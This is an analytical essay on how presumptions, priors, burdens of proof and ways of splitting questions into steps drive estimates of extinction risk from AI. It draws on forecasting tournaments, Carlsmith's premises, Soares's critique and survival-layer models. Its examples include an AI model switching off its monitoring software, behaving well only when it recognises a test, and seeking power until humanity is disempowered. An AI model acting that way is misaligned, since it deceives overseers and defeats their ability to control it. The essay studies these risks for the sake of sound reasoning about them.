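Base rates can support estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds, so people often presume one outcome and ask whoever disagrees to prove the other. Sceptics presume that AI will turn out safe, as other inventions have. People who fear extinction presume that machines more capable than humans will be dangerous. Both groups call their presumption the default, but they may mean a hypothesis that a test could reject, a prior probability, or a rule about who must prove what before anyone acts. Someone who confuses these meanings can wrongly conclude that people who think catastrophe is unlikely have no reason to want precautions.

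### What a default can mean

Suppose an AI company wants a new model to run its data centres, and the worry is that the model might switch off the software that monitors it.

A null hypothesis is a claim that researchers keep until they get a result that would be very unlikely if the claim were true. In a safety test, it could be that the model never interferes with its monitoring. If testers give the model 100 opportunities to interfere and it takes none, they keep the null hypothesis. This support is weaker than it sounds, because a model that interfered 1% of the time would pass the same test 37% of the time. The testers could instead have presumed danger, with the null hypothesis that the model interferes at least 3% of the time. Such a model would pass at most 4.8% of the time (0.97^100), which is below the usual 5% threshold, so the testers could reject that hypothesis and report a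 finding of safety from the same data.

A prior probability is a degree of belief. Carla, an engineer at the company, starts with a 2% prior that the model would interfere 3% of the time and a 98% prior that it never would. By Bayes' rule, 100 clean trials multiply her odds of danger by 0.048 and cut her estimate from 2% to about 0.1%. If she suspects that a dangerous model would recognise the tests and behave, the clean results are weak evidence of safety and her estimate stays near 2%.

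A burden of proof is about what to do. Suppose that using the model would save the company $10 million and that sabotage would cost it $1 billion. The company gains on average only if the probability of sabotage is below 1%. Before the tests, Carla is 98% sure that the model is safe, but the remaining 2% is above that threshold, so she has good reason to make the developers prove that the model is safe before she lets it run anything.

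Conversely, someone could put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 20% and, without contradiction, still want regulators to prove their case first, perhaps because they accept Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a state shouldn't restrict people based on contested beliefs.

Confusing a null hypothesis with a prior can do harm. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors found no studies of whether the virus could spread between people and announced that there was no evidence that it could. When people asked for evidence that it couldn't, the doctors replied that this was the null hypothesis. A sensible prior for transmission between people would have been high, since the related SARS virus had spread that way in 2003.

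### Two groups of forecasters, two starting points

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Tetlock, has studied how people with opposite presumptions argue about AI. By the end of its 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records. The gap persisted through months of discussion. Alexander and other readers suspected this was because many participants were new to the arguments and hadn't had time to absorb them.

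The institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to one another and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31.

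The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The debate contributed little even to that small convergence. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, three of them because governments had started paying attention to AI risk. Only one mentioned a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

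The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The worried experts started from what humans did to less intelligent species. Both accepted that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", but Rosenberg and colleagues report that the groups disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics found it extraordinary to say that AI would kill off a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried experts found it extraordinary to expect that species to survive alongside something smarter.

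The slogan can't settle their argument because it applies equally to both sides. A probability of 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence 208 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Moving a worried expert from 20% to 0.12% would take equally strong evidence in the other direction. Each side can therefore fairly tell the other that its evidence isn't extraordinary enough, and neither gains anything by being the first to raise the burden of proof.

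Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with median estimates of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried experts. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried expert in 2045. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, a halving of the population, or a severe drop in average well-being.

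| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics' median | Worried experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

For the whole thousand years, the medians were 30% and 40% (medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for all of them). So the sceptics presumed that things take a long time, not that AI was safe forever, and this made their estimates very low when the question had a deadline of 2100.

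Many of the sceptics also thought their own numbers were alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were "too damn high". Like Carla, they had low priors and still wanted precautions.

A further obstacle was that each side wanted proof but would accept it mainly from its own members. The institute asked what participants would think if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. The worried experts would have been much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't have changed their estimates. The sceptics would have learned most from hearing that superforecasters had become concerned.

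Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about who had the burden of proof. One commenter thought it lay with the worried side, which has to explain why the future will break with the past, while sceptics need only point out that nothing like this has ever happened. On that view, the worried experts relied on long theoretical arguments because their position required them. Another commenter agreed but thought that needing such arguments didn't excuse the experts, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

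The second commenter is right that a task's difficulty doesn't justify a lower standard of evidence. But "nothing like this has ever happened" also applies to people keeping control of machines smarter than themselves, so the historical record favours the sceptics only if we choose to read it as a record of human survival.

### Who predicted AI progress better

If the sceptics' presumption of slow change were a good guide to AI, it should have helped them predict the next few years. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the two groups' probabilities with what AI systems later achieved.

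| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If these four results were independent, they would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI progress by about 65. The real factor is much smaller, because the same advances in language models raised all four scores.

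Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. The sceptics' presumption therefore worked well in general but badly on AI. The institute found no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, so these results don't show whose p(doom) to trust.

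Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly asks people to rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now give an 8.5% chance that AI will matter as much as the rise of humans, and experts give 11%. The two groups now roughly agree on how big a change to expect, though a change that big would not necessarily involve any deaths.

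Benjamin Todd, another member of that survey's panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He again found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

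Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a separate survey about 2025 were close to the results on most tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, respondents predicted 40% and the best system scored 40.7%. The clearest miss was on a test of hacking skills, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%.

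These results weaken one reason for a low p(doom), the belief that very capable AI is far off. They are less relevant to whether such systems would be dangerous. Both groups in the 2023 study already expected powerful AI this century.

### The case for presuming safety

The investor Marc Andreessen made a well-known case for presuming safety in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He complained that people who warn of extinction offer no testable hypothesis and fall back on the fact that nobody can prove extinction won't happen. Some of them had proposed drastic measures, up to airstrikes on data centres, and Andreessen wanted extraordinary proof before anyone acted on such a fear.

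The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, also thought that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case, and that they were too willing to reduce people's freedom and give the state more power in response to a risk that is far from certain.

There are two arguments for presuming safety, one about belief and one about action. The first is that if the history of inventions is the right comparison, extinction starts out improbable and only strong evidence should change that. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on a prior that the worried experts reject. The second is that bans and airstrikes are certain to do immediate harm, so whoever proposes them should have to justify them. This argument would hold even if the prior were higher. It is strongest against the most drastic measures and gives no reason to object to those that do little harm, such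 as testing a model before release.

Andreessen's complaint about testability is partly fair. The worried experts in the 2023 study did name a test. They would become less worried if, by the end of 2030, neither METR, a group that checks AI models for dangerous abilities, nor a similar organisation had found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the median worried expert would then have lowered their estimate only from 25% to about 23%. Such a small change is reasonable for someone who thought there was only a one-in-four chance of such a finding by 2030, but it means that years of good news would barely affect the estimate. The median sceptic was more responsive to bad news and would have gone from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding.

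Another weakness of presuming safety until someone proves danger is that the proof might arrive too late to use. A regulator who waits for proof that a drug is harmful can still withdraw it after some patients have fallen ill, but nobody could withdraw an AI system that had already taken control.

### Whether deep uncertainty is a reason for calm

Cowen has also argued that nobody knows enough to be very worried. In the essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that no one at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea what they would bring. The same is true of AI, so Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. Cowen also suspects that long reflection makes people gloomier than they should be, because it is much easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it might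 survive.

Alexander, who put the chance of extinction at 33%, gave the name Safe Uncertainty Fallacy to the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. As a test case, he imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. The outcome would be as uncertain as any could be, and few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander tried several ways to make Cowen's argument work. One was that the base rate of things killing humanity may be so low that only a strong argument could outweigh it. But there is no base rate for alien starships, and for AI there are too many. Alexander contrasted the hundred or so major inventions that did not wipe out humanity with about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human ancestor replaced a less intelligent one. The second class is weaker than it looks, because a species that gradually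 evolves into another hasn't been wiped out by it, but it still shows how easily someone can produce a base rate close to 100%.

Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures. The aliens might want to study humans, share technology with them, convert them to a religion or settle on Venus. If each possibility is treated as equally likely, the chance that the aliens kill everyone is 1%, and adding another hundred harmless possibilities halves it. But listing a hundred different reasons why the aliens might attack would raise the estimate just as easily.

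Alexander's own advice for total ignorance has a similar flaw. He would give a 50% probability that "bloxors" are "greeblic" if both words were meaningless to him. This is the principle of indifference again, and a different list of possibilities would give a different number. Ignorance alone supports neither Cowen's low number nor a high one. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential Risk* observed that people who really were that uncertain would move towards the middle, so optimists would become more worried and pessimists less.

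Cowen isn't consistently agnostic, either. In the same essay, he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. He cites the printing press, which contributed to religious wars but which almost anyone would choose to keep. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, he can't use this argument from past technologies to predict that they will be good on balance.

Cowen makes a better argument in a passage that Alexander didn't quote. He expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, and he answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that American dominance and the long period without radical technological change are ending anyway, so people face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and with AI they at least get something in return. He adds that AI might help with other threats to humanity, and that China may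 build it if America holds back.

Cowen's argument is about choices, and it can be right even if p(doom) is high. It depends on the difference between the risk with AI and the risk without it. If building advanced AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the decision is close if not building it carries 8%, but not if it carries 0.5%. Cowen gives no figures, and the argument is incomplete without them, because "there is no safe option" doesn't mean that the options are equally dangerous. Cowen does support work on alignment and has funded some of it.

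### The case for presuming danger

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He thought that well-qualified commentators were forgetting this when they dismissed the risk of extinction from AI as unlikely.

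The principle follows from simple arithmetic. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* that has probability *p*, it is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*

If a loss is a thousand times larger, the same precaution is justified at a thousandth of the probability. By this reasoning, the sceptics' 0.12% is no reason to relax, because if the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the expected toll would be roughly ten million deaths. A precaution that removes only a tenth of the risk requires a probability ten times higher than one that removes all of it, so the case for acting depends on how well the precaution works as well as on how bad the disaster is.

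The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a classic example of what can happen when the burden of proof is in the wrong place. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, advised against flying because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. Contractors normally had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, but one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that this time the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. They had worrying data from earlier flights but no proof. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

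Nobody at that meeting needed to think an accident was probable to justify waiting. The shuttle had flown 24 times without the loss of a crew, but lives were at stake and delaying the launch until a warmer day would have cost little, so even a small chance that the seals would fail was reason enough to wait. AI developers can't count on a short delay being enough. A long one would be expensive, and nobody knows how long it would have to be. Challenger is also famous because the engineers were right, and launches postponed over seals that would have held don't become case studies.

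It is also hard to set a low bar for AI risk without setting it equally low for other risks. On Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 500 lives. That would justify considerable spending to prevent almost any catastrophe someone could invent, including one caused by not building AI. Price's principle is a good reason not to ignore a risk of 0.12% or 1%, where there are at least arguments and evidence to examine, but it can't be used to rank risks too small for anyone to estimate.

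The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne go further. They start by supposing that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then ask what could save it. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, sees an advantage in this approach because it shifts the burden of proof to people who are confident of survival. They have to say what they are assuming about AI systems and about how institutions will cope. This is a useful way to organise an argument, but supposing that AI will destroy humanity doesn't make it more probable.

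### The precautionary principle and its scope

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for putting the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk, and European regulators often appeal to it. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh describes it roughly as saying that a decision-maker shouldn't choose a policy that is likely enough to cause very serious harm. It is an alternative to cost-benefit analysis, because the benefits no longer count once a grave harm is likely enough.

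This seems to favour a ban on powerful AI if the risk of extinction is high enough. But Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, argues that the verdict depends on whether one judges each AI release separately or the whole series together. Companies release a long series of AI systems, each slightly more capable than the last. Any one release may add very little risk, even though the whole series adds a lot.

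Suppose the principle forbids any choice with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new model carries an independent 0.1% risk. After *n* releases, the total risk is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| What the regulator judges | Risk of catastrophe | Verdict with a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One release | 0.1% | Allow |
| Ten releases | 0.996% | Allow |
| Eleven releases | 1.09% | Forbid |
| Fifty releases | 4.9% | Forbid |

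Two regulators who agree on every probability and apply the same principle can reach opposite decisions if one considers each of the fifty releases separately and the other considers the programme as a whole. The first approves every release, while the second forbids the programme. The first may even have to approve them, because each release brings benefits, such as better medicine or public services, at a risk too small to trigger the principle.

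Vredenburgh reports Thoma's argument that the regulator can't just stop after the tenth release, because real thresholds are vague. Nobody can say that a 0.996% risk is acceptable and a 1.09% risk isn't, so one more release never seems to make the risk unacceptable. Nor can the regulator choose a policy that the principle supports at every scope, because its verdicts at different scopes conflict.

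The size of the harm can build up in the same way as its probability. Vredenburgh compares some AI risks to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but the system still withstood shocks because banks in trouble could borrow from others. No single reduction looked dangerous, but eventually a shock arrived that the system couldn't absorb. If hospitals, armies and markets all come to depend on connected AI systems, an inspector who checks each system separately could pass every one and miss the danger. Central banks now run stress tests on banks to find such weaknesses, and Vredenburgh thinks researchers need to develop similar methods for AI.

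Weighing expected harms against benefits avoids most of the problem, because it has no threshold. If each of fifty releases does more expected good than harm, so do all fifty together. The problem returns when someone uses a low threshold to decide which risks to ignore, as Price's principle allows. A company could ignore a one-in-a-million risk from each of ten thousand decisions and end up with a total risk of about 1%.

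The principle doesn't specify a scope, so decision-makers must choose one. Vredenburgh expects culture and politics to influence how far ahead they look, and doubts that politicians will look far enough ahead to ban powerful AI, given how they have handled climate change. The choice of scope also affects how people interpret a p(doom). A developer who says the next model is almost certainly safe and a critic who says building ever more powerful models is too dangerous may have the same beliefs about every model in the series.

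## How splitting the question into steps favours one outcome

Some forecasters try to avoid base rates by splitting catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying them together. This makes the estimate easier to inspect. But the way the steps are arranged can bias the estimate towards safety or danger, even when the forecaster chooses every probability to reflect complete ignorance.

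Suppose the outcome of advanced AI depends on four independent things: whether developers can control it, whether companies are careful, whether governments cooperate, and whether monitoring works. A forecaster who knows nothing about them gives each a 50% chance of going right. If catastrophe happens only when all four go wrong, its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If humanity survives only when all four go right, the probability of survival is 6.25% and that of catastrophe is 93.75%.

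A forecaster who gives each of four independent steps a 50% chance of going wrong can put the probability of catastrophe at either 6.25% or 93.75%. The forecaster is equally ignorant in both cases. The four steps have sixteen possible sets of outcomes, each with a probability of one in sixteen. Everything goes wrong in one set, everything goes right in another, and the other fourteen are mixed. The estimate is 6.25% if the forecaster counts all the mixed sets as survival and 93.75% if they are all counted as catastrophe. Whether humanity would survive a mixed result depends on how the world works, and giving each step 50% doesn't settle it.

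| Number of steps, each at 50% | Catastrophe, if it needs every step to go wrong | Catastrophe, if survival needs every step to go right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Adding steps widens the gap, although the forecaster has learned nothing.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In the 2021 report that discussed chimpanzees and mice, Carlsmith also estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against people's wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be, so permanent disempowerment would count even without extinction. The systems he considered would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and would make plans and understand how power could help them.

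| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems, at a price they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
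| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and would have added a point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to above 10%. He considered all of these numbers very uncertain. Low and high values for the same six steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

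Carlsmith worried that adding premises might in itself lower the estimate, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90%, for example, can't get more than 53% from six premises, however strong the case for each. He also worried that people don't adjust the probability of each later premise enough when they assume the earlier ones are true, and he acknowledged that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false.

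As a check, Carlsmith compressed his six-premise argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original result. He also reworded both versions so that each premise described things going well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because he was already used to the six-premise version and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent.

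### Which outcome gets the leftover cases

Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave the premises in the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of that disagreement was about AI, but Soares also objected to the method. He argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps end up near 1 in 2^*n*, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, with Carlsmith's 5% in between. The effect showed up in Soares's own estimate too, which fell from 77% to 69% when he put quick numbers on all six premises.

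Rewording the premises positively doesn't answer this objection, because cases where some things go well and others go badly still count as survival. Humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of six things goes well, so a 50% chance for each gives a 63 in 64 chance of safety. Soares instead suggested a list of things that must all go right. Humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Those weren't his own estimates, but they sound no less moderate than Carlsmith's.

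Carlsmith's reply was that this result depends mainly on whether humanity really needs all three. It might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The same question applies to his own premises, and both calculations leave out a term. For Carlsmith's version, the complete formula is

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(catastrophe if some premise is false)

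By allowing an extra percentage point or two, Carlsmith in effect put the last probability at 1% or 2%. At 10%, his total would be 14.6%. Soares's example needs a similar term for the chance of surviving without all three conditions. If that chance is 30%, the overall probability of survival rises from 22.5% to 46%. With accurate values for the missing terms, both layouts would give the same answer, but a forecaster who leaves the term out sets it to zero by default.

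Soares later set out a longer list in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), in which he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He listed more than a dozen conditions for survival, including that a leading organisation has enough time to make its system safe, that researchers foresee every lethal problem, and that nobody leaks the technology. He concluded that "destroying the world is the default." If survival required twelve independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be about 7%.

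A reader objected that Soares hadn't listed a crucial premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. In the formula's terms, Soares had implicitly put the chance of surviving a failure near zero. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is so limited that an early system could easily surpass it. He may be right, but that is an argument about AI that needs its own probability in the calculation.

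### Four layers of protection

Carlsmith began with what has to happen for catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, began with what could prevent it, and described four possibilities:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful.
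- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as four stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster has to pass through the holes in every slice. They define "doom" as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Their figures cover a few thousand years, so they aren't comparable with Carlsmith's for 2070.

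In their table, each probability of success assumes that the layers above it have failed.

| Layer | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
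| Doom | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The last row is the product of the chances that each layer fails. The alignment fan's figure, for example, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6. The pessimist's chance of failure for each of the four layers is nine times the strong optimist's, so the pessimist's chance of doom is 9⁴, or 6,561, times as high.

Cappelen and colleagues, like Vredenburgh, say that their approach moves the burden of proof to sceptics. But multiplying the probabilities favours survival by default, because doom requires all four layers to fail. A sceptic who offers no explanation and gives each layer a 50% chance of holding still arrives at only a 6.25% chance of doom. Raising each layer's chance of holding to 75% lowers the result to 0.39%, almost exactly the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100.

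They think the table shows that dismissing the risk requires unreasonable confidence. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must be at least 75% confident that one or the other of alignment and oversight will work to keep the chance of doom below 5%. But the requirement looks mild when the confidence is spread evenly, since 53% on each of the four layers is enough. Their case for a substantial risk therefore depends on their specific reasons to expect each layer to fail. For instance, investment in AI is enormous, and a ban would need the agreement of countries that are racing one another. If those reasons are good, a 50% chance of success for each layer is too high.

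### Why ignorance doesn't fix the number

Grossi (2025) replied in *What are the odds?* that equally ignorant people could get other numbers from the same four layers by dividing them more finely, even though the moderate optimist's 50% on each layer looks like a fair way to express ignorance.

Grossi's example is that people would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the AI doing the overseeing is aligned. He therefore split oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and gave each half of the original 50%. Once alignment has failed, only the methods that don't rely on it can work. The chance that oversight succeeds at that point is 25%, and doom is

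0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

A successful ban on powerful AI is also a crude form of oversight. Grossi counted it as a third kind and split the 50% chance of successful oversight equally among the three. If the ban and alignment have both failed, only one kind remains, with a 16.7% chance of success, and the estimated chance of doom rises to 10.4%.

These figures also depend on which events are given a 50% chance. If aligned AI always provides oversight, as Grossi assumes, then a 50% chance of alignment accounts for the whole 50% chance of oversight. That leaves no chance that other methods provide oversight when alignment fails, and the chance of doom is 12.5%. Another forecaster could consider those other methods separately and, knowing nothing about them, give them a 50% chance of working, which brings doom back to 6.25%. A third could think of two independent methods that don't need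 aligned AI and give each 50%. The chance that at least one works would then be 75%, and the chance of doom would fall to 3.1%.

The list of layers may also be incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that readers could add an option for other survival stories, but doubt that this would prove the strong optimist right. Grossi calculates that a single catch-all layer with a 50% chance of success would halve the probability of doom to 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the probability falls to 0.4%. Nobody knows how many unknown stories there are, so Grossi sees no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range.

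A forecaster could just as easily add a catch-all for unknown dangers. One unknown danger with a 50% chance of destroying humanity by itself would raise the estimated probability of doom from 6.25% to 53%, and four such dangers would raise it to 94%.

The principle of indifference gives every listed possibility the same probability, so its answer depends on how the possibilities are divided, as it does for the possible futures after an alien starship arrives. A forecaster can list "oversight works" as a single item or list each method of oversight separately. Both lists may be accurate, and the forecaster may know nothing that favours any item on either, yet they give different probabilities for the same event. More careful multiplication can't remove the difference. The forecaster needs a reason to prefer one division, and not knowing which items are more likely isn't such a reason.

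### What would justify a layout

Engineers face the same choice of calculation and can usually settle it because they know how the machine works. A plane that can fly on any one of its four engines loses power only if all four fail, while a four-stage rocket reaches orbit only if all four stages fire.

For AI, the causal structure seems mixed. A technical plateau resembles a spare engine, because if nobody can ever build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, it doesn't matter whether alignment would have worked. A permanent, worldwide ban would give the same protection. Alignment and oversight are more like the rocket, since they have to work for every powerful system. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of aligning their systems, the chance that all ten would succeed is only about 35%. But one failure need not be fatal if the other nine systems could help contain it.

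Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about time. They expect AI to repeatedly gain new abilities that existing safety methods can't control, with each gain creating a period of danger until the methods catch up. Small risks would then add up, as they do over a long series of AI releases. Oversight is only one row in their table, but by their own account it has to keep succeeding over a long period, so a single 50% estimate for that row leaves out their best argument about it.

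Success in one area may also make up for failure in another. Soares accepts that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination between governments. In the example with four things that could go wrong, the probability of catastrophe is 31% if it takes at least three failures and 69% if it takes at least two. Someone who doesn't know how many failures humanity could survive has little reason to assume either that one is enough for catastrophe or that all four are needed.

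Splitting a question into steps also requires evidence about how the steps depend on each other. Soares gives the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and reached a very low probability, but Trump won. Soares thinks Silver overlooked that a common cause could make a candidate succeed at every stage, so each early success should have raised the probability of the next. Carlsmith agrees that a good argument should make such common causes explicit, for instance by including "Trump is a very effective campaigner" as a premise. But he adds that some predictions, such as that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, really do require several unrelated things to happen and deserve little credence.

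A common cause can change the AI estimates a great deal. Suppose a forecaster gives the pessimist and the strong optimist in the table a 50% chance each of being right. Each layer, considered separately, then has a 50% chance of success, just as it does for the moderate optimist. But the chance that every layer fails is the average of 65.6% and 0.01%, or about 33%, which is over five times the moderate optimist's 6.25%. If the first layer fails, that is evidence for the pessimist's view, so the next layer's chance of success drops from 50% to 18%.

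| How the four steps are related, with each at 50% overall | Catastrophe, if it needs four failures | Catastrophe, if survival needs four successes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| Either all 90% likely to succeed or all 10% likely | 33% | 67% |
| All succeed or fail together | 50% | 50% |

How the question is split matters less the more the steps depend on a common cause. Soares thinks the conditions on his list all depend on how competently humanity handles AI, so he accepts that the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. He says the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists.

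Steps can also depend on each other without sharing a common cause. Grossi imagines that an accident leads governments to cut off AI research, but a powerful system emerges anyway, largely by improving itself. People would then have only outdated methods for controlling it, so the attempted ban would have made oversight less likely to work. Carlsmith describes a more hopeful case, in which early accidents lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. One failure would then make the next less likely, and the chance of catastrophe would be lower than if the steps were independent.

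Soares doubts that such warnings will come. He thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and he expects people to waste any warning they do get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus. Carlsmith partly sympathized with the first point and considered raising his fifth premise, the chance that such damage leads to the disempowerment of nearly everyone. Raising it from 40% to 80%, with the other five premises unchanged, would raise his overall estimate from 5% to about 10%.

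## Whether the choices can rest on evidence alone

Carlsmith and Soares disagreed mostly about AI itself, but every way of estimating p(doom) also involves choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as which inventions to count as threatening, or whether to assume humanity survives when only some things go wrong. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether such choices have to rest on moral judgments.

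### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't do their job without such judgments. Scientific reasoning involves accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and no evidence makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner didn't rely on the more familiar points that scientists choose what to study and bring their prejudices to work, because a critic can reply that neither is part of scientific reasoning.

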